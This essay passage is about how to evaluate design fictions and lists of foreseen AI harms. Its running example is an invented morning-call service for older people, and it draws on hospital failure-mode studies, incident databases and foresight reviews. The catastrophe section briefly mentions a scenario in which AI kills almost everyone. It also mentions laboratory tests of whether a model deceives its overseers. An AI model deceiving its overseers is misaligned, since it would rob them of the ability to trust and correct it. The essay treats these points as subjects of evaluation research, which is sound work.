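Influence alone is a poor measure of a speculative artifact, because an artifact can reveal a real harm that officials ignore, or change a policy while exaggerating the danger. Baumer and colleagues argue that evaluators should judge a design fiction by the kind of knowledge its makers hope to produce. They illustrate the problem with five made-up reviews of a made-up research paper. Every reviewer claims to be an expert, yet two would reject the paper, two would accept it and one is neutral, mainly because they expect its design fictions to do different things.

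### Six standards for one complaint form

Baumer and colleagues describe six frames, or sets of standards, that reviewers bring from different traditions. The complaint form about Morning Call, the invented service that phones older people each morning, would do well under some and badly under others.

In critical design, a work succeeds if it makes people question something they take for granted. The complaint form could do this for a county official even if no county ever paid for visits based on a score.

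A reviewer trained in literary theory treats the work as a story and looks at which assumptions about the technology it exposes, how thoroughly it explores the consequences, and who speaks for whom. Baumer and colleagues contrast two films. In *Ambition*, made for the European Space Agency, a teacher in the far future tells a student why the Rosetta space mission mattered. In *A Day Made of Glass*, from the glassmaker Corning, generic people do generic things with the company's products. By this standard the complaint form has a weakness, because Joan never speaks and readers know her only through her daughter's comments and the company's small print.

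Studio criticism comes from art and design schools, where a teacher or a group of students spends between five and fifty minutes critiquing a piece of work to teach its maker how to improve it, rather than to grade it. Such a session could help the Morning Call team fix the form before any aide sees it, but it wouldn't show whether the finished form had revealed a harm.

In a user study, researchers use the fiction as a prompt to learn about the people who respond to it. A clumsy or deliberately "broken" fiction can work well if the responses are informative. The reviewer in this tradition wants to know exactly what the researchers told participants, and why they didn't check their interpretations with the participants. The aide's remark that she would coach clients to groan on the phone would count as a success even if the team had written the form badly.

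Engineers use scenarios and personas (composite fictional users) to work out what a system must do. For instance, they can use a set of scenarios about a cash machine to check whether it could pay out before somebody enters a PIN. The Morning Call team could likewise check whether any sequence of events lets a score cancel a visit before a nurse has seen the client. A form that led to no such requirement would fail by this standard.

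In the last frame, the reviewer treats a fiction as a thought experiment and asks which beliefs about people and computers it exposes. The reviewer has no reason to demand a working prototype. Morning Call, for example, exposes the belief that people tell a machine the truth about their health.

Baumer and colleagues offer no checklist for evaluating design fiction because they think it is too varied for one. Criticizing a provocative design for not reflecting a user study, they argue, is like criticizing a small qualitative study because its results aren't statistically significant. This is fair, but a maker whose work fails by one standard can always say that it was meant for another.

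### When plausibility matters

Plausibility is the easiest criterion to avoid. Baumer and colleagues write that reviewers should not expect a fiction written mainly as a story to be true, plausible or realistic, because its purpose is to draw attention to questions and assumptions that might otherwise go unnoticed.

Some works make a plausible point through an impossible premise. One workshop story, for example, makes a point about helpful assistants by having a help screen guide a vampire to its next victim.

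The exemption doesn't work for a warning, because a warning is a request to spend money, pass a law or abandon a product. A diplomat who has watched *Slaughterbots* needs to know whether the assumptions Paul Scharre disputed are true. The main principle Baumer and colleagues propose leads to the same conclusion, since someone who issues a warning claims to know something about what could happen.

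An evaluator should write out the chain of events that the work presents as a danger and check each link, ignoring fantastical elements such as vampires. Makers could help by stating, before they release a work, whether they mean to provoke debate, list harms or forecast events. This would prevent them from redefining their aim later to avoid criticism.

### Measuring a list of harms

A team that claims its artifact finds harms can measure the resulting list of harms in at least six ways, but a team that wants a good score can cheat on all of them.

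Breadth is the number of types of harm on a team's list, or a measure such as entropy that also reflects how evenly the entries are spread across those types. A team can raise its breadth score by adding one careless entry for each type.

Novelty is the share of a team's harms that are missing from a published taxonomy. The MIT Risk Repository, a public collection, has 967 risks from 43 earlier frameworks, according to *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025). Nearly any harm will fit under something in a list that long. Joan's lost visits would probably go under a broad heading about denied services, so scorers should compare causes as well as categories. A team can also get a high score by picking a short, old taxonomy or by inventing absurd harms. Someone outside the team should therefore choose the taxonomy, and people who know the work should confirm that each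 new harm could happen.

Specificity is how clearly an entry identifies what the system does, who it harms and how. In the risks that developers describe in model cards on the hosting site Hugging Face, Rao and colleagues found entries such as "makes mistakes" and "generates confusion". Of 64,116 cards with a section on risks, 96% had text that exactly duplicated another card's. Vagueness is common in security work too. In *Finding Security Threats That Matter* (2019), researchers marked 15 of one industrial team's 27 threats as having insufficient information, because the team had not identified an attack scenario or a weakness to exploit. But a team can fake specificity by adding details, so scorers should credit only details that would change the remedy.

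People can easily overstate how severe or likely a harm is. Hospitals have long made such judgments using failure mode and effects analysis, in which a team maps a process, lists what could go wrong at each step, and scores each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection. Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012), in *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, examined two teams in English hospitals that had done this for two antibiotics. The teams scored the severity of most failures between five and seven, but staff who had reported similar incidents recorded no harm or minor harm. Shebl and colleagues suggest that the teams may have imagined the worst outcome, while the staff were reporting what they had seen happen.

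The teams then multiplied their three scores to set priorities, which Shebl and colleagues consider invalid because the scores are only rankings. An 8 is worse than a 4 but not necessarily twice as bad. For Morning Call, a frequent nuisance and a rare disaster could get the same total:

3 × 8 × 8 = 8 × 3 × 8 = 192

Anyone who wants a particular problem fixed can also give it a 10. It would be better to report severity and likelihood separately, with likelihood as a number of clients out of 100.

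Precision and recall compare the list with what happens later:

recall = recorded incidents that the list had named ÷ all recorded incidents

precision = listed harms that later occurred ÷ all listed harms

Security researchers already use similar measures. In *A descriptive study of Microsoft’s threat modeling technique*, Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen had 57 master's students analyze a system with STRIDE, a method based on six categories of threat. They counted valid threats per hour, incorrect threats and overlooked threats, and concluded that the students missed many threats.

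A team can get good recall by listing very many harms, or good precision by listing only a few very likely ones. Vague entries improve both, because an entry such as "makes mistakes" matches almost any incident. In the industrial case above, the researchers did not count vague threats as incorrect, so both teams had perfect precision even though more than half of one team's threats were too vague.

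Finally, a team can count documented changes to decisions. This measure matters most to Joan, but a team can inflate it with trivial changes or ones it had already planned. To guard against this, the team can write down its plan before the workshop, then use process tracing on the changes that seem important.

### What happened when hospitals checked

No published study of a speculative artifact about AI reports its recall. None of the hospital studies used fiction, but they give some idea of the recall to expect from careful people who know their work.

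The two antibiotic teams had named the type of failure in 13 of 22 reported incidents, or 59%. Seven of the nine incidents they missed involved omitted doses, the most common failure in the hospitals' database. Perhaps people who go through a process step by step tend to overlook the possibility that a step won't happen. This should concern the makers of Morning Call, because the worst harm in it is also an omission. *Evaluation of failure modes and effect analysis for routine risk assessment* reports that a similar analysis of lung radiotherapy at a British center had covered 25 of 38 incidents, or 66%.

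The antibiotic result was not a forecast, because the incidents dated from January 2006 to January 2009 and the teams met in 2009. Members could have remembered some of the incidents. A team imagining a product that doesn't exist yet would probably do worse.

*Assessing the validity of prospective hazard analysis methods* (Potts, Anderson and colleagues, 2014) compared two workshops on the same London service for patients taking the blood thinner warfarin. Each had five participants, matched by profession. One group spent two hours answering "what if" questions and named 61 risks. The other spent six hours on a version of failure mode and effects analysis and named 72. Each group found fewer than half of the other's risks, even when the researchers counted partial matches. Deciding what counted as a match was difficult, and the two researchers who compared the lists at first reached only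 moderate agreement (a kappa of 0.48).

Potts and colleagues used the overlap to estimate how many risks both groups had missed. Biologists do something similar with fish, by tagging one catch and counting the tagged fish in the next. The six-hour group found about 37% of the other group's risks. If it had also found 37% of all the risks, the total would be

72 ÷ 0.37 ≈ 195

A more careful formula estimated a total of 190 risks. The two groups had named about 110, which leaves around 80 that nobody mentioned. The true total may be higher, because the formula assumes that the groups worked independently, but both had the same facilitators and the same diagram of the service. The formula also estimates how many risks people might name, not how many harms will occur. Still, a design team can use this method before launch.

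Both groups' lists also largely omitted the risks that earlier investigations had found most serious, which arose when patients passed between the service and others, such as their family doctors. The diagram covered only steps that the service controlled. One group did raise whether patients understood their treatment, but "parked" the issue because it didn't fit the procedure. A diagram of Morning Call that covered only the company's own software would also exclude the county's payment rule.

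Yet nine of the ten participants said their workshop had identified the most serious hazards. This is a good reason not to measure success by participants' satisfaction.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Before Morning Call launches, one group reads the complaint form in a workshop and lists 40 harms, while another works through a checklist and lists 20. Over the next two years, the company records 30 incidents. The workshop group had listed 12 of them and the checklist group 9, with no two incidents matching the same entry on a group's list.

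| | Workshop | Checklist |
|---|---|---|
| Harms listed | 40 | 20 |
| Incidents named beforehand | 12 of 30 | 9 of 30 |
| Recall | 40% | 30% |
| Precision | 30% | 45% |
| Hours of work, including preparation | 120 | 18 |
| Hours per harm found | 10 | 2 |

The workshop found more of the harms, but a larger share of its entries were false alarms, and each harm it found cost five times as much. Which method is better depends on how bad it would be to miss a harm. A company that can easily investigate 28 false alarms should prefer recall, while one whose engineers will stop reading after ten entries may need precision.

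The company also needs to know what the workshop adds to the checklist. If six of the incidents appeared on both lists, the workshop found six that the checklist missed, at 20 hours each, and the checklist found three that the workshop missed. Together they found 15 of the 30 incidents, a recall of 50%. Twenty hours is not much time to spend finding a serious harm, such as polite clients losing their visits, but it is a lot for a minor one, such as the voice mispronouncing surnames.

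Chance could easily explain the difference between 40% and 30%. The methods differ on only nine incidents, with six favoring one method and three the other, and a fair coin tossed nine times would split at least that unevenly about half the time. Real comparisons have the same problem. In *A replication of a controlled experiment with two STRIDE variants* (2022), teams using one variant found an average of 2.5 correct threats per hour and teams using the other found 3.57, but the second group's results varied so much that the gap is weak evidence of a real difference. A single product will rarely produce enough incidents to show which method is better, so companies would have to pool their results.

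### Harms that never happen

Suppose the workshop warns that polite clients will lose visits, and the company responds by sending a nurse before it can cancel any visits based on a score. Nobody loses a visit, so the warning looks like a false alarm, and the workshop's precision falls because the company acted on the warning. Potts and colleagues acknowledge a version of this problem. They write that safety would ideally improve after an analysis and the changes that follow, but that it would be hard to isolate what the analysis contributed.

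People still argue about the best-known case, the Y2K bug, which threatened to make computers misread the year 2000. Organizations spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs, and little went wrong on the day. That alone doesn't show whether the repairs were necessary. But countries that had spent much less also had few serious failures, which suggests that some of the work was unnecessary, though hardly all of it.

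After introducing the nurse's check, the company that makes Morning Call could, for comparison, keep calculating which visits the old rule would have canceled and count how many of those clients the nurse found unwell. A county with too few nurses to check everyone could also introduce the check in randomly chosen districts first. Withholding the check would be harder to justify if there were enough nurses.

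Suppose that five of the workshop's 28 false alarms had led to a change, and the paper records confirm three of them as real. The workshop's recall rises to 15 out of 33, or 45%, and its precision to 15 out of 40, or 38%. The checklist named none of the three, so its recall falls to 27%. The other two should stay in a separate column as unresolved. Otherwise, a team could excuse every false alarm by saying that the warning had prevented the harm.

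### Harms that nobody records

Recall also depends on who records the incidents. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) reports that the AI Incident Database had 1,460 incidents, while the OECD's monitor had 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards. The two databases define incidents slightly differently. The OECD's monitor also groups news reports within a four-day window, so it may record the same event again if a newspaper covers it months later. The same list of harms could therefore have quite different recall when measured against each database.

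*From Incidents to Insights* (2025) explains that databases of this kind get their incidents mainly from news and trade media. Journalists seldom report that an older woman like Joan now gets three visits a week instead of seven. Her loss is also neither sudden nor public, so it would fall outside one repository's definition, which *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025) quotes as requiring "a sudden known or unknown event" that becomes public.

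The boundary has also been a problem for the AI Incident Database. Two years after its launch, the database had a backlog of reports that revealed a potential for harm but did not meet its criteria, according to *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (2022). The paper proposes keeping these reports in a second tier, as "issues". A team scoring a list of early warnings should look at that tier.

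Rao and colleagues compared the risks that developers and researchers write about with 869 recorded incidents. Malicious use made up 22% of the incidents and 17% of the researchers' risks but only 4% of the developers', which looks like a blind spot among developers. Socioeconomic and environmental harms made up 18% of the researchers' risks but 4% of the incidents. Rao and colleagues think this is because slow harms take longer to appear and attract less news coverage. That is plausible, but researchers could also be overestimating these harms. The database can't settle the question, because it may be missing the harms in dispute. The percentages also don't measure recall, since a list could devote 22% of its entries to malicious use without naming any incident that occurred.

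For a single product, the best remedy is to look for harm without waiting for a complaint. Morning Call's makers could have a nurse visit 200 randomly chosen clients each year and ask aides what has changed. This would cost more than searching a database, but it could find cases like Joan's.

### Catastrophes

Waiting is a hopeless way to evaluate a story such as *AI 2027*, in which AI kills almost everyone. If the story is right, nobody will be left to score it. If nothing happens for a while, we learn very little. Suppose that one person puts the chance of catastrophe at 1% a year and another at 0.1%. Their chances of seeing ten quiet years are

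0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.904 and 0.999¹⁰ ≈ 0.990

Someone who initially thought the two were equally likely to be right would still give the more worried one a 48% chance of being right after those ten years.

Evaluators can check the early steps in a story. They can score claims about AI progress that specify a date, record near misses, and test in a laboratory whether a model will deceive the people overseeing it. A story deserves more attention if the evidence supports its early steps, and less if it doesn't. Evaluators can judge the final steps only by examining the argument for them, and experts may continue to disagree about it.

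### What foresight programs have learned

Some foresight programs have checked their own earlier work. In 2009, a group of conservation researchers listed 15 little-known issues that might affect the world's wildlife. In *Ten years on*, Sutherland, Fleishman and colleagues (2019) reviewed how each had developed in the scientific literature and the news. They counted five issues with widespread effects, including microplastic pollution and synthetic meat, six with moderate effects, one with low effects, and three that had not emerged.

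If moderate effects count as a success, 11 of the 15 topics succeeded, or 73%. This is a respectable figure, and the researchers deserve credit for publishing the failures. However, the figure resembles precision, not recall, because the review started from the topics on the list. Measuring recall would require listing the most important conservation issues of 2019 and counting how many the group had named. The group also reviewed its own scan and included no baseline, such as topics chosen by ordinary conservation journalists in 2009. Because the review relied partly on publications and news, any attention the scan drew to its topics could have raised the score, which is the opposite of the problem with averted harms.

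Successes are also reported more often than failures. The introduction to *A 2026 horizon scan for biodiversity conservation in South Africa* mentions the five topics that became major issues and the six that grew in importance, but readers have to infer that four others did neither.

AI researchers have begun to separate predictions from outcomes by date. Tang and colleagues built RiskLens, their incident search, from data ending in October 2024, then tested it on 150 products from the following twenty months. For 85.3% of these products, a language model preferred the incident RiskLens chose to the one chosen by a simple text search, almost the same share as for earlier products. But the model was judging whether an incident seemed relevant to a product, not whether the product later caused a similar harm. Tang and colleagues could use the same split by date to test that, if they made sure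 that any language model involved had no information about the later incidents.

*Improving the safety of radiotherapy treatment processes via incident‐driven FMEA feedback loops* describes a simpler method. A safety officer compared incoming incident reports with a list of failures the team had already predicted, and could catch the mistake when staff reported a listed issue as new. Checking reports as they arrive is much easier than reconstructing two years of incidents afterward, and it keeps the list useful in the meantime.

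### A protocol for one team

A company could combine these lessons in six steps, shown here for Morning Call.

1. **Seal the lists.** Before launch, each group writes down at most 20 harms. Each entry states who would suffer, what would cause it, and how many clients out of 100 it would affect in the first year. Groups also keep a list of subjects they parked. Somebody outside the company stores dated copies, so that nobody can improve an entry later.

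2. **Use a comparison group.** The company randomly assigns staff and aides to read either the complaint form or a checklist with a few incident reports, for the same length of time. Two separate groups for each method would also let it estimate, from their overlap, how much everyone missed.

3. **Find independent coders.** Two people who don't know which group wrote which list decide whether each incident matches an entry, and publish how often they agreed. Vague entries count as misses. Independence can't be taken for granted. In 12 of the 17 collaborative papers in the review of scenario research by Barnett and colleagues, the people who created the scenarios also evaluated them.

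4. **Log the decisions.** The product manager files the current plan before the workshop, then records every later change with its date, its reason and the person who made it. The log should include harms that the company considered and chose to accept. If a change removes a harm, the company keeps calculating what the old design would have done.

5. **Look for incidents.** A nurse visits a random sample of clients, and a safety officer checks each complaint and each finding against the sealed lists. Harms that match no entry are especially important, because they reveal what every group overlooked.

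6. **Set a review date.** The company chooses the date before launch, perhaps two years ahead, and commits to publishing the results whatever they are. This would help correct the bias toward successes that Cheon and colleagues noticed.

The protocol would add perhaps a few weeks of work to a two-year project, most of it for the nurse. If the company abandons Morning Call after reading the lists, there will be no incidents to count, and the only evidence that the workshop helped will be the log entry recording why it did so.
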